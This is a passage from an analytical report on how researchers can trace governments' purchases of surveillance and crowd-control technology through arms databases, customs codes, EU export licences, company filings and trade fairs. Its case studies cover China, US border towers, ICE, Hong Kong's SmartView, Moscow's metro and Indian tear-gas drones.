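Surveillance technology bought by offices other than the police is the most troublesome omission for the equipment-to-wages ratio. China Brief estimates that the official total excludes billions of dollars of security-related urban management and surveillance projects. If a city's management office buys the cameras that the police monitor, the police accounts include the officers' wages but not the cameras, and the ratio comes out too low.

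## Arms transfer databases, export records and sellers' disclosures

Budgets, tenders and job notices come from the government buying the equipment. When equipment crosses a border, the exporting country may also record it, and the seller may describe the sale to inform shareholders or attract customers. These records can reveal purchases that the buyer would rather not disclose. But diplomats and researchers designed the main international databases to track preparations for war, so they cover tanks far better than crowd-control machines.

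### Databases built around weapons of war

The best-known source is the Arms Transfers Database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which covers deals since 1950. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, the database covers only major weapons with a military purpose, such as armoured vehicles, guided missiles and unmanned aircraft weighing at least 20 kilograms when loaded. The weapons must also go from one country to another's armed forces, intelligence agencies or paramilitary forces, which include some police forces. SIPRI leaves out small arms, ammunition, trucks and most support equipment.

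SIPRI's researchers work from open sources, including newspapers, company press releases, parliamentary records and governments' own reports, so the database doesn't depend on governments admitting to their purchases. The researchers add a deal only when they have reliable information that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. However, a SIPRI entry that agrees with a company's press release may not independently confirm it, because the entry may be based on that release.

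The database measures deliveries in units of military value, not money. In 2021 Italy delivered 50 second-hand Centauro armoured vehicles to Jordan, each worth 0.9 million units, for a total of 45 million. A single new French Rafale fighter counts for 55 million. That weighting makes sense for comparing armies, but fifty armoured vehicles would be much more useful than one fighter to a ruler facing a crowd. For studying domestic coercion, the totals are therefore less useful than the individual entries, which sometimes mention what the weapons are supposedly for.

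SIPRI publishes its data quickly, and released the 2025 figures on 9 March 2026. But it counts only international transfers, which is a serious limit. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026) reports that China's imports of major arms fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as the country made more of its own. Import figures would therefore give a badly misleading picture of the trend in China's arming. Import figures for police equipment have the same problem, because they leave out launchers that a Chinese city buys from a Chinese factory.

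The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms relies on governments to report their own transfers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks them each year for their imports and exports in seven categories of major weapon, from battle tanks to missiles, and for transfers of small arms. Reports on the previous calendar year are due by 31 May. Governments can also choose to report what they bought from their own industries.

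Only 75 states reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) in 2025, up from 71 the year before, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). That is about two in five UN members. UNODA nevertheless estimates that the register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. But China, France and Italy all failed to report for 2015, according to World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018). The paper also criticises the register for leaving out the whole range of military electronics and sensors, including surveillance systems.

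Two of the register's categories include unmanned combat aircraft. A government could perhaps list a police drone that drops tear gas under one of them, but these categories also cover fighters and attack helicopters, so few officials would think to look there for a crowd-control drone.

Many governments also publish the value of their arms exports. SIPRI warns that these governments have no agreed definition of "arms" and use different lists, so two countries that export the same riot gear can report different totals.

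### Customs codes that mix whips with walking sticks

Customs statistics cover nearly all goods that cross a border, so they don't depend on a definition of what counts as a weapon. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes mean the same thing everywhere, and many add digits of their own. Large trading countries usually publish figures within a month or two, while some others take more than a year.

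Export records are hard to interpret because customs codes mostly describe what goods are made of or how they work. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025) list the goods that the EU bans or controls to prevent torture and executions, with customs codes for each. Every code is prefixed with "Ex", which means that the listed item is only part of what the code covers. Sjamboks, which are heavy whips, share a code with walking sticks and riding crops, and equipment for spraying tear gas can share one with ordinary spray guns. A jump in exports under either code could easily have nothing to do with police.

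Since 2022 drones have had their own customs heading, which sorts them mainly by weight and separates those that can fly only by remote control from the rest. This separation concerns how the drone is steered. It doesn't show whether a human decides when to release gas, because either kind of drone could release it automatically or require an officer's approval.

Buyers can also adapt civilian equipment for police use after export. At a police technology fair in the eastern Chinese city of Lianyungang in September 2026, a company showed a one-person aircraft called the ZR-028. Tay (2026) reported in *How to catch a baddie* that the Chinese police version has searchlights, loudspeakers and equipment such as net launchers. Foreign buyers take the aircraft without the police equipment and use it for tourism and outdoor sports. If a foreign police force bought the civilian version and later added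 a net launcher, the customs record would still show a light aircraft.

Software is even harder to trace. If a police force downloads a facial-recognition program, there is normally no customs record because nothing passes through a port. The program may appear in customs records only if it arrives inside a camera or server, and that record describes the hardware.

### What European export licences add

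The EU's anti-torture rules are the closest thing to an international record of crowd-control equipment. Their two main lists cover goods that companies may not trade in and goods that they need a licence to export. A British notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/24* (2025), records that the current, longer lists came into force on 20 August 2025.

The first of the new lists bans equipment for releasing injurious amounts of tear gas from the air, including inherently inaccurate equipment, but expressly excludes the drone itself. It also bans remote-controlled gas dispensers fixed to walls or ceilings inside buildings such as prisons. The second list covers multi-barrel launchers, including those mounted on unmanned ground vehicles, whether fired by hand or by remote control. The rooftop tear-gas launchers imagined earlier would probably fall under the second list because they are outdoors. A European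 company could export them with a licence, which would leave a record.

An export ban can make licensing records less informative, because law-abiding companies don't apply to export equipment they are not allowed to sell. The records therefore contain the fewest applications for the equipment that regulators consider most abusive. The only exception to the ban is for museum displays, and EU governments approved no exports under it in 2024.

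Even the licensed trade is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Report on export authorisations in 2024* (2025) appeared in November 2025, almost eleven months after the end of the year it covers. Seven countries granted 248 licences, and the other twenty received no applications. Governments refused two applications, one to export portable tear-gas equipment to Chile and one to export a drug used in lethal injections to Israel. A licence does not cover a fixed quantity, so 248 licences could cover a few hundred gas sprays or many thousands. The Commission says that the data are too limited to support conclusions. They also predate the longer lists of controlled goods. If the Commission keeps to the same timetable, it will publish the first full year of data on licences for multi-barrel launchers in late 2027.

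A separate EU law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers surveillance software. It defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that facial recognition does not automatically qualify, because people also use it for purposes such as unlocking devices. Software that analyses stored video might qualify if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. Cameras that film people in public places do not qualify, but a whole system that connects cameras to AI could.

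An exporter of items that are not on the control list must notify the authorities if it knows that a customer intends to use them for repression, but not if misuse is merely possible. A company that sells facial recognition to a foreign police force could therefore conclude, perhaps honestly, that it has nothing to report.

The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, dated June 2026, gives export licensing figures for 2024, nearly eighteen months after that year ended. EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, 233 of them for systems that intercept telephone and other communications. Governments issued 293 licences and 13 refusals, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. Researchers can use these figures as a guide to the trade in phone interception, but can learn very little from them about facial recognition, because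 much of that trade never needs a licence.

Human Rights Watch has criticised how the Commission publishes these data. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* explains that the reporting guidelines separate the type of technology from its destination. If one table lists two interception systems and two hacking tools, and another lists two exports to each of two countries, readers cannot tell which country bought what. Through research between 2024 and 2026, Human Rights Watch identified some individual trades that a single combined table could have shown. BalkanCSD reports that these included exports of interception systems and intrusion software from Bulgaria, Poland and other countries to destinations such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

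### Three machines in five records

The table covers three products a company might sell to a foreign police force. The last two rows apply only if the exporter is in the EU.

| Record | Usual delay | Tear-gas drone | Robot dog that fires a net | Facial-recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | About ten weeks | Only if it weighs 20 kg or more and has a military purpose | No | No |
| UN Register | Five months or more | Unlikely | No | No |
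| Customs statistics | One month to more than a year | Yes, but mixed with other drones | Yes, but mixed with other machinery | Only if shipped inside hardware |
| EU anti-torture licences | About eleven months | No licence for a banned gas dispenser; drone not covered | Probably not, because the lists do not mention nets | No |
| EU dual-use licences | About eighteen months | Perhaps the drone, if its performance is high enough | Probably not | Only if designed for covert surveillance |

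A European exporter would need a licence under the anti-torture rules if the robot dog carried a tear-gas launcher instead of a net. If the buyer and the manufacturer were in the same country, all three products could be in daily use without appearing in any row.

### Researchers who start from the product

Because official records miss so much, some researchers look for the equipment itself. The Omega Research Foundation, a British organisation, studies the manufacture, trade and use of police and security equipment. Its researchers collect manufacturers' catalogues, visit trade fairs and identify weapons in photographs from protests and places of detention. A photograph of a spent gas canister can show its model and maker, which connects a sale to the equipment's use in a way a licence can't.

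Searching companies' catalogues and fairs can find a product years before regulators give it a category. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control*, a 2015 report by Michael Crowley, who now works at Omega, examined remote-controlled devices for spreading tear gas, including drones. The EU did not add drone-mounted dispensers to its banned list until 2025. But catalogues and fairs mainly show what companies want to sell, and a device that appears in several catalogues may have no buyers.

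Omega also campaigns for tighter rules. Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025), a statement by a consortium of six anti-torture organisations, welcomes the new lists and asks the EU to also ban multi-barrel launchers and control exports of batons and handcuffs. That position is a reason for caution when Omega judges a policy, but it matters less when Omega identifies a canister, because anyone can compare the photograph with the catalogue.

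The most widely cited count of countries using AI surveillance is the AI Global Surveillance Index by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2019. Feldstein searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources for evidence that a government was using AI surveillance, and noted which companies had supplied it. He found such use in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. An update in 2022 raised the count to 97 of 179 countries.

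The index records where the technology is present. It counts a country with one trial of facial recognition in an airport as a user, just as it does a country with cameras on every street, and Feldstein did not try to separate lawful uses from abusive ones. Some of the increase between 2019 and 2022 may reflect better information. The original categories were smart-city platforms, facial recognition and "smart policing". These are nearly all sensing systems, so a country could start buying robots that use force without its score changing.

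### What Hikvision told its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business to investors, first in a prospectus before the shares go on sale and then in annual reports. These documents can expose a government's purchases by accident, because investors want to know where the company's money comes from.

The Chinese camera maker Hikvision, which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, won surveillance contracts in five parts of Xinjiang in 2017 and 2018. Four were counties in the mainly Uyghur prefecture of Hotan. The contracts were public-private partnerships, in which a company builds a system, helps to run it and recovers the cost over many years. Hikvision set up a separate subsidiary for each project, and accounting rules required it to name these subsidiaries in its annual reports. One was Moyu Haishi Electronic Technology. Moyu is the Chinese name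 of Karakax county, so readers could tell from the subsidiary's name where to look for the contract.

Tender documents described what the cameras were for, which the filings did not. In 2018 IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance, reported that the Moyu project called for facial-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. The annual report confirmed that Hikvision had taken on the project and put a company in charge of it.

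The US Commerce Department added all five subsidiaries to its trade blacklist in March 2023. In late 2024 the Financial Times reported, based on a company filing, that Hikvision had withdrawn from the contracts. This is good evidence that Hikvision was no longer running the systems, but it does not show that anyone switched the cameras off, since the counties could have kept them or hired another company.

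### Why a filing deserves more trust than a brochure

A contract disclosed in a listed company's annual report is better evidence than a claim made at a trade fair, where exaggeration carries little risk. Auditors check the company's accounts, regulators can fine it and its directors for inventing a contract, and investors who lose money can sue. Hikvision's disclosure is especially credible because the company had nothing to gain abroad from drawing attention to its work in Xinjiang.

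An invented example shows how much the source of a claim can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of companies have a certain police contract, and that they mention it in 90 percent of brochures and legal filings alike. Companies without the contract falsely claim it in 60 percent of brochures but only 5 percent of filings. An analyst who reads the claim in a brochure should raise the probability that it is true from 20 to 27 percent, while one who reads it in a filing should raise it to 82 percent. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the claim is to appear if it is true than if it is false, is 1.5 for brochures and 18 for filings.

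An annual report that does not mention a product is poor evidence that nobody bought it, because companies need only disclose what would matter to investors. Hikvision's annual sales are about 90 billion yuan, so a 2 million yuan order for armed robots would be about 0.002 percent of sales and could be counted under "public service" customers without being mentioned separately. Companies may also withhold customers' names to protect commercial or state secrets, and a small, unlisted manufacturer may publish no accounts.

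Filings are also vague about how a machine works. Product manuals explain this better, and they are more reliable than brochures because customers use them to operate the machine and would soon complain if a manual described, for example, a safety catch that didn't exist. But a manual covers everything the machine can do, and the customer may have bought a cheaper version or turned some functions off.

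### The robot dog at Lianyungang

The Lianyungang fair ran from 7 to 11 September 2026 alongside an annual forum on public security, which attracted more than 2,100 delegates from 139 countries, regions and international organisations. The exhibits included the AI Patrol Net-launch Robot Dog Pro, made by the Chinese company Nexwise. Tay reported that it fires a net at a person who raises a knife, and that it is trained to respond "on its own" to more than 200 scenarios. If this is accurate, the robot is a force-capable system, because it can restrain someone, and it may do so without human authorisation.

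Tay photographed the robot firing its net at a fair, which shows that the launcher worked there. The photograph doesn't show whether the robot fired on its own or an operator outside the frame triggered it by remote control. Tay was also in China on a programme organised by the China Public Diplomacy Association. That doesn't make the report wrong, but an organised visit is a poor setting for testing a product.

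The figure of 200 scenarios is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't show how many end in force, which is what an analyst needs to know. A "response" could be a spoken warning, a message to a control room or a net. The claim would still be true if the robot called an officer in 199 scenarios and fired in one. The scenarios include recognising suspicious behaviour, and a net would be unsuitable for much of that.

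The sales figures also need careful reading. According to Tay, devices "such as the robodog" have gone to 30 prefecture-level cities in nine provinces, or roughly one in ten of China's cities at that level. Users include the regions of Ningxia and Guangxi and the city of Zhuhai, and the robot was used at China's National Games in 2025. It is unclear from Tay's wording whether all 30 cities bought robot dogs, or whether the ones they bought could fire nets. Companies often sell a plain model first, and the name "Pro" suggests that a simpler version of this one exists. The figure of more than 20 export countries covers "the robodog and other tech solutions", so it may include countries that bought no robot. These figures therefore do not establish that 30 Chinese cities have autonomous machines that use force.

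At another police fair, in Beijing in June 2026, Chinese companies said their devices could reduce the number of people a police force needs, at a time when frontline officers were in short supply. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Tiandy camera that measures the heart rate and blood pressure of up to six people at once. Tiandy recommended four cameras for an interrogation waiting area, enough for two dozen detainees.

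The sales pitch is good evidence of what sellers think police want, but it doesn't show that any force has cut its staff. A shortage of officers is an ordinary reason to want the camera. The camera can also report when an officer leaves a detainee unattended or questions someone alone, which would push a police station to keep more people on duty.

Tiandy also said that its results were more than 90 percent accurate, which is almost impossible to check without knowing how it tested them. If it means that each reading is within 10 percent of the true value, a detainee with a blood pressure of 140 could get a reading from 126 to 154, a range that includes both healthy and worrying levels. It might instead mean that nine readings in ten are correct, in which case a buyer would also need to know how wrong the tenth could be.

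### Checking a claim against awards and use

Nexwise's claims are easier to investigate because the company names places. A researcher could start by searching award notices from Zhuhai, Ningxia and Guangxi for the company, the product and phrases such as "robot dog" and "net launcher". Because many police contracts go to middlemen, the researcher should also read the attachments to awards that other companies won. Some cities may have borrowed robots for a trial or bought them through a larger project, so finding only five awards across 30 claimed cities would not prove that the company had lied.

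The next step is to match the model across the records. An attachment to the procurement record might show that a city had ordered a patrol robot with a camera and a loudspeaker, which would confirm the sale but weaken the claim that the robot was bought to use force. Repeat orders for nets or gas cartridges would suggest that police were firing them.

The last step is to establish whether the equipment was used. Photographs from the National Games could show whether the robots on duty carried launchers, and local news or court records might describe an arrest in which a robot fired one. For exports, the researcher would look for the buyer's tender or pictures from the destination country, as Omega does with gas canisters. The evidence for each check should come from someone other than the seller.

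### What sellers disclose about human approval

The phrase "on its own" doesn't specify what an officer must do to keep the robot from firing, which is the fact that matters most to a ruler who fears refusal. The phrase could describe a robot that detects a knife, aims and waits for an officer to approve the shot, in which case the officer can refuse by doing nothing. It could also describe one that fires unless an officer stops it within a few seconds, so refusing requires the officer to act in time. Or it could describe one that fires without telling anyone first, which someone could prevent only by disabling the robot beforehand.

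Neither the number of scenarios nor the number of cities distinguishes between these arrangements. Sellers have reasons to be vague. At a fair for understaffed police forces, a company gains by stressing how little supervision its robot needs, but it would probably stress to a European regulator that a person stays in control. Both descriptions could be accurate if the buyer can choose the setting, so an analyst should treat each as describing one possible setting.

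The EU's export controls on launchers apply whether an officer fires by hand or by remote control, and they have no separate category for launchers that fire automatically. An export licence for an automatic launcher would therefore look the same as a licence for one with a trigger, so EU licence records would not show which kind a state bought.

A manual would be more useful if it covered the robot's factory setting, who can change it, and what the robot does if it loses contact with the control room. It might also cover whether the robot records who approved each shot. A robot still depends on the people in the control room if it stops when the connection fails, but not if it carries on and fires, even if an officer normally approves every shot.

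## Purchases of border, police and crowd-control systems outside mainland China

A purchase can be evidence of a government's motive only if governments with other motives seldom make it. Chinese records alone can't show whether they do, so buyers elsewhere have to be compared too. Five cases cover a wide range: US Customs and Border Protection's surveillance towers, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's software, Hong Kong's police cameras, facial recognition on the Moscow metro, and Indian police drones that drop tear gas. The relevant facts in each case are what the system does, what it cost, who has to approve its use, and whether the buyer then employed fewer people.

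### Watchtowers on the American border

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs camera towers along the borders with Mexico and Canada. In the newer ones, software picks out people and vehicles and alerts Border Patrol agents. The official name, Autonomous Surveillance Towers, refers to this detection and tracking. Agents still have to go to the spot and make any arrests, so the towers are sensing systems. The *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists three main performance requirements, none of which involves force: detection, availability and data transmission.

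Smith (2026) reported in *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* that the defence company Anduril would receive $363 million, or at most about $1.8 million a tower. FedScoop reported a December 2025 award to Anduril of more than $360 million for towers. The amounts are so close that the two articles may well describe the same contract, so adding them together could count it twice. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, approved $34 million for up to 42 autonomous towers, or roughly $0.8 million each. The newer towers have a longer range, but their price may also include installation or upkeep.

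CBP had 803 towers when GAO examined the programme, and plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034. (GAO also gives the current number as 830, but only 803 is consistent with the plan to add 1,497.) CBP expects about $1 billion for the programme from a spending law Congress passed in July 2025. At $1.8 million each, that would buy about 550 towers, little more than a third of the planned additions, even if CBP spent nothing on upgrading old ones. CBP has therefore probably not yet ordered most of the additional towers.

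Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) quotes the agency's 2022 prediction that autonomous systems would reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance. Many of those people watch screens in communications centres. Employing fewer of them would be routine modernisation, because they are not the people who would have to use force.

Congress set aside $2.7 billion for border surveillance technology in the same law that, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), provided more than $2 billion for bonuses to recruit, reward and keep CBP's officers and agents. By spring 2026 Border Patrol had 21,471 agents, the most in its history, and was aiming for 25,000, as reported in HSToday's *U.S. Border Patrol Sets All-Time Staffing Record with More Than 21,400 Agents*.

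Towers are also part of a $46 billion "smart wall" of steel fencing, cameras and sensors on the Mexican border. Santana (2026), in *Trump administration’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ races ahead on the US-Mexico border*, reported that construction was moving quickly even though crossings were at their lowest in decades. A government may buy more surveillance even as the immediate problem shrinks, perhaps because it promised voters a wall, and it need not doubt its agents' loyalty to do so.

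### Software and recruits at ICE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people from inside the United States. In April 2025 it awarded the data-analysis company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to streamline and expand deportations, according to Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump*. ICE also uses a "Hurricane Score" and a "Risk Classification Assessment", both reportedly based on AI, when deciding whether to release migrants or monitor them electronically.

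Software of this kind can influence whether someone stays in detention, but it can't restrain anyone. If officers nearly always follow its score, the software in effect determines whom they detain, although they could still refuse.

In late 2025, DHS said ICE was also on track to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year, according to Federal News Network's *CBP increases hiring incentives, amid record DHS recruiting year* (2025). ICE offered recruitment incentives of $10,000 and lowered its minimum age for officers to 18. Paying the incentive to all 10,000 recruits would cost $100 million, more than three times as much as the Palantir contract.

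The hiring totals rule out the possibility that ICE was buying software to manage with fewer officers. A leader who doubted an agency's loyalty might find a hiring drive more useful than software, because it lets the leader choose thousands of new officers at once. The totals can't show whether anyone had that aim, and the bonuses and lower age limit are equally consistent with an ordinary need for more officers.

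### Hong Kong's SmartView cameras

In March 2026 the Hong Kong police asked the legislature for HK$4.07 billion (about US$520 million) to expand SmartView, a network of about 5,000 police cameras and 6,000 belonging to other bodies. They want about 60,000 cameras by 2028 and another 6,500 by 2031. The funding paper, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), allots 32 percent of the money to fibre-optic connections, 22 percent to hardware and 9 percent to software. Legislators approved the funding the same month, although some had worried about the cost, according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026).

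Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, defended the price by saying that the cameras made up only 1 percent of it, according to The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion*. That is about HK$41 million for some 55,500 additional cameras, or HK$730 (US$94) each. The figure is implausibly low for an outdoor police camera unless many of the additional cameras already exist. The police plan to connect cameras in tunnels, housing estates and sports venues, so counting only camera purchases would badly underestimate the network's growth.

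The paper gives unusually detailed information about labour. From 2028–29 the police expect to save staff time worth HK$19.7 million a year, mainly because officers will spend less time finding and watching footage. According to a footnote, the savings "cannot be realised through deletion of posts" because the officers also do other work. The police will use the time saved for other duties. Staff to manage the system will cost HK$25.7 million a year from 2032–33, so on the police's figures SmartView will then take up more staff time, by value, than it frees.

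The expansion will cost HK$5.7 billion up to 2036–37 and save HK$178 million, about 3 percent of the cost. Reducing the wage bill is therefore unlikely to have been the government's main reason for choosing the project.

Hong Kong police activated facial recognition across the city's surveillance camera network on 16 November 2026. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that only a small number of trained officers may use it, that they need a supervisor's approval each time, and that someone has to review whatever the software flags. The approving officer must hold at least the rank of inspector, according to local press reports collected in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026). In the same collection, the police are reported as saying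 that they lack the computing power to run facial recognition on every camera. They could relax that limit by buying more processors.

These rules cover permission to search for a face, but not the force officers might use later when arresting the person. The police credited SmartView with helping to solve 990 cases by February 2026 and 2,192 by the end of October, before facial recognition was activated citywide. By October it had also helped them arrest 2,831 people, though each arrest still required officers. These are the police's own counts, and "helping" is a loose standard.

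### Facial recognition on the Moscow metro

Moscow police have used Sfera to arrest people before protests, but a search for police buyers could easily miss it because it also handles metro payments. Bernard reports that Russian public-private partnerships developed Sfera, so one year's city budget may not show its full price, as with Hikvision's partnerships in Xinjiang.

Bernard summarises a study that classes Sfera as an administrative system that the police have co-opted. A transport official who approved the purchase may have wanted shorter queues, and the system may have shortened them. In that case, an analyst could learn almost nothing from the original buyer's motive about how the police later used the system.

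Arrests that officers make with Sfera's help don't show whether Moscow's police force grew or shrank. Finding out would require staff figures from before and after the system went into service, preferably with metro officers listed separately from riot police.

### Tear gas from Indian drones

In February 2024 police in the northern Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. The drones are the only force-capable system among the five cases, and their buyer answers to an elected state government.

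A police operator flies the drone and releases the gas, so a person still authorises its use. But the operator may be far from the crowd, and can gas people whom a whole line of officers with hand-held launchers could not reach. This reduces the number of people who would have to refuse before the gas stopped. In Haryana that number was still more than one, because large numbers of police and paramilitary officers also stood at the barricades and fired gas from the ground.

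The drone could have appealed either to a police chief who doubted those officers or to one who trusted them and wanted to keep them out of range of stones, and a purchase order for the drones would look the same in both cases.

India's Bureau of Police Research and Development publishes the size of each state's police force, including its armed police. Researchers could use these figures to check whether Haryana reduced its armed units after it began using the drones. They would also need the purchase date, since the drones' use at one protest shows only that Haryana had bought them by then.

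### What each disclosure system makes visible

The American system is best at showing who received the money. USAspending, a public website, lists individual federal contracts and orders with the company, the amount and a short description. Even a large contract may not show how much an agency will buy when it is signed. In September 2023, US Customs and Border Protection gave three companies contracts for surveillance towers that fixed the terms but not the quantity, so the evidence of purchases is in the later orders.

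Audits add facts that an agency has little reason to publicise. GAO found that by late 2025 DHS had not approved a cost and schedule baseline for the tower programme, which dates from 2022. Without one, nobody can reliably judge whether the programme is late or over budget. Such audits depend partly on the department's own records. In October 2025 DHS decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its largest purchases, although officials said they had restored at least part of it by May 2026.

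For software, DHS also keeps an official inventory of its uses of AI. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, an advocacy group, examined it and found nearly 200 applications, many previously unknown to the public. According to Biometric Update, Shah complained that DHS had failed to provide accurate procurement data or identify its contractors, and that some programmes listed as "retired" had continued under other names. Her group wants DHS to shut such systems down, so its judgement of them is not neutral, but anyone can check whether the inventory lists a contractor for a given programme.

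Hong Kong's records are most useful for showing the full cost of a project, including the staff to run it, but they are easy to miss. The Hong Kong Government's *Capital Works Reserve Fund* estimates list SmartView under "Computerisation". The funding paper refers to an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox" for identifying wanted persons, among other uses, and never uses the phrase "facial recognition", so a keyword search like ChinaFile's or Kondi's might have missed this HK$4 billion project. The police also proposed to engage a contractor directly, citing geopolitical and supply-chain risks. Without an open tender, there would be no tender document, which usually gives the most technical detail.

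Russia's Unified Information System publishes tenders and contracts from public bodies across the country, so it is the natural place to look for Moscow's purchases. Since 2022 the government has restricted the information published there, especially about suppliers, to protect them from sanctions. A researcher may therefore be able to find that an agency bought facial recognition, but not to search by seller as Beraja and colleagues did in China.

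India divides its procurement records among a central portal, an online government marketplace and the states' own tender sites. Police equipment may not appear in any of them if one government body makes it for another. The Border Security Force's Tear Smoke Unit, for example, makes tear-gas munitions for police forces and in 2022 unveiled a launcher that fits on a drone. A state police force ordering from it might have no reason to invite bids. India's Right to Information Act lets citizens request government documents, but largely exempts the Border Security Force.

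Elections are a poor guide to how much a government discloses about these systems. Voters directly elect only 20 of the 90 members of Hong Kong's legislature, yet the SmartView paper gives a monetary value for the staff time that cameras will save, a figure missing from GAO's assessment of the towers. The documents differ because the Hong Kong police wrote theirs to obtain money, while GAO's auditors visited border stations and reported that equipment was going unwatched. The Hong Kong paper is useful evidence of what the police planned, but it is unlikely to reveal their failures.

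### The same machines under different governments

| System | What it does | What a person must do | Armed officers after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP towers | Detect and track people and vehicles | Respond to an alert and make any arrest | Record number of agents by spring 2026 |
| ICE software | Organises deportation cases and assesses risk | Arrest and detain people | Hiring drive for 10,000 officers |
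| Hong Kong's SmartView | Watches crowds and searches for faces and number plates | Approve each face search, review the result and make any arrest | Time saved goes to other police duties |
| Moscow's Sfera | Recognises metro passengers | Make any arrest | Officers still make arrests |
| Haryana's drones | Drop tear gas | Fly the drone and release the gas | Officers still hold the barricades |

Four of the five are sensing systems, and both elected and authoritarian governments own them. British police also have facial-recognition vans. Without the country names in the table, a reader would have trouble telling which country had which system, and might well attribute the tear gas to the wrong one.

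Governments elsewhere may buy these systems for reasons similar to those of Chinese local governments, which bought facial recognition after unrest. Bernard reports that a security crisis influenced the introduction of four of the six systems in the study, which covered democracies and authoritarian states. The researchers also found that the systems enabled authoritarian practices in different ways. The Chinese and Russian systems involved information control and pre-emptive arrests, while safeguards that existed mainly for show were more of a concern in the American and Israeli systems. The researchers chose only six systems, partly because enough information about them was available, so the findings don't show how common these patterns are.

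Those differences lie mostly in how officials use a machine once they have it. Possession is weak evidence of motive because it is so common. Suppose that 80 percent of governments that want to stop depending on loyal police buy facial recognition, and that 60 percent of all other governments buy it too. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3. An analyst who thought there was a 5 percent chance that a government had this motive should raise the estimate to 6.6 percent after learning of the purchase. The percentages are invented, but Feldstein found AI surveillance in more than half of the countries surveyed in 2022, so the share of other governments that buy it can't be very low.

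Machines that can use force are rarer and might warrant a higher ratio. Haryana's drones are a reason not to set it too high, because police may buy such a machine even when they still have plenty of officers willing to fire tear gas.

### Testing the one fall in armed staff

In these cases, only the figures for the US border with Canada show machines increasing while armed staff decreased. According to GAO, Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors there between 2019 and 2024, while the number of agents fell 6 percent, from 2,073 to 1,948. Annual arrests rose from 6,618 to 24,968, or from about three per agent to nearly thirteen. Someone with only these figures might conclude that the towers had replaced agents and made the rest four times as productive.

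The details contradict this. Only one of the 28 new towers was autonomous. Another 18 were in the Spokane sector in the north-west, where staff in a communications centre have to watch the camera feeds. Nearly four-fifths of the arrests in 2024 were in one sector, Swanton, and officials attributed the surge partly to travellers who could enter Canada easily and then crossed the border on foot or by car.

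Border Patrol also wanted more agents. It raised authorised posts from 2,306 to 2,512, and the share filled dropped from 90 to 78 percent. Officials attributed the vacancies to high housing costs, a shortage of money for relocating staff, and compulsory postings to the Mexican border that had prompted experienced agents to retire. The agency offered recruits up to $30,000 to work in remote places. If it had been deliberately replacing agents with technology, it would have abolished their posts or left them unfunded instead of paying to fill them.

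The new equipment increased the need for the unarmed desk specialists who monitor Border Patrol's cameras and sensors. Border Patrol had filled only 88 of 115 of these posts, and officials in three sectors said the shortage kept them from watching everything. In August 2026 the agency was still working on incentives to recruit and keep these specialists, according to GAO.

The number of CBP pilots and boat crews on the northern border also fell, from 162 to 147, but CBP lost aircraft there too, including one of its three drones. Flight hours still rose, which officials attributed to several factors, including milder winters and modern equipment that needed less maintenance.

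The comparison will become harder after 2027. Border Patrol hired heavily between 2007 and 2009, and those agents will start becoming eligible to retire as hundreds of autonomous towers go up. If the number of agents then falls, an analyst will need to know how many of those who left were eligible to retire and whether CBP advertised their jobs again.

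## What the records leave out

A purchase that left no record, or whose record has disappeared, is much harder to notice than missing staffing figures for the Canadian border, which an analyst at least knows to ask for. Xinjiang is the clearest case, because other evidence shows that its government was buying surveillance equipment on a huge scale. Yet ChinaFile found only 176 notices from the region among 76,375, or about 0.2 percent. Xinjiang has about 1.8 percent of China's population, so a share in proportion to its population would have been roughly 1,400 notices.

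### Why Xinjiang had so few notices

ChinaFile thought it likely that officials had deleted some notices after journalists wrote about them. But it also found that some provinces post on the national procurement website much more diligently than others, and it could not rule out that offices in Xinjiang had bought equipment through other channels.

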